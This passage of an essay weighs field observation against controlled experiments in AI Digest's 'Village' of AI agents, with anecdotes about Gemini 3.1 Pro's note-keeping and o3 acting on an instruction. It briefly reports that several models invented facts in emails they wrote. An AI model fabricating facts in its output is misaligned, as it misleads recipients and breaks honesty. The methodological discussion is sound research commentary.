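Tekofsky defends the Village as a field experiment rather than a laboratory, "more like going into a real village and doing anthropology", and argues that the real world doesn't allow neat repetition.

This is a good reason not to treat 2025 and 2026 as two arms of one experiment, but a weaker reason for having no control group, because groups that run at the same time share the same news, level of novelty and internet. AI Digest couldn't have recreated April 2025 a year later, but it could have put a template page beside the agents' page in either year. In economics, "field experiment" usually means a randomized comparison in an everyday setting, and what Tekofsky describes is closer to field observation.

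None of the public runs by AI Digest or Andon Labs seems to have had a proper control arm. AI Digest's comparison of two scaffolds comes closest, though it produced no scores. The newsroom trial tested two versions of a shop on similar customers, but one after the other. The Village's two chat rooms resemble parallel groups, but one had stronger models, which could explain any difference between them.

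A control group would cost money and address only the question it was designed for, while observation can reveal things nobody would have thought to test. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a long list of discussion threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The staff looked through its memory and found that it had sensibly marked threads where agents were only talking to themselves. When it later condensed its notes, it described those threads as a threat to its sanity. The saved notes show each step, so the explanation is convincing without a control group.

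Observation can also show that something is possible, and one clear case is enough. If agents once wrote a story and arranged a public reading of it, then agents can do that with the help they had. Repeated observation can show that a failure is common. If several models invent facts in emails written for different goals, a single bad prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

The log can sometimes support a claim about the effect of a single message. The clearest case is the park instruction, which named the solution. o3 acted on it at once after weeks without progress, so coincidence is unlikely. Most interventions leave no such evidence, and the log can't show what Tekofsky's call for more creativity added in 2026.
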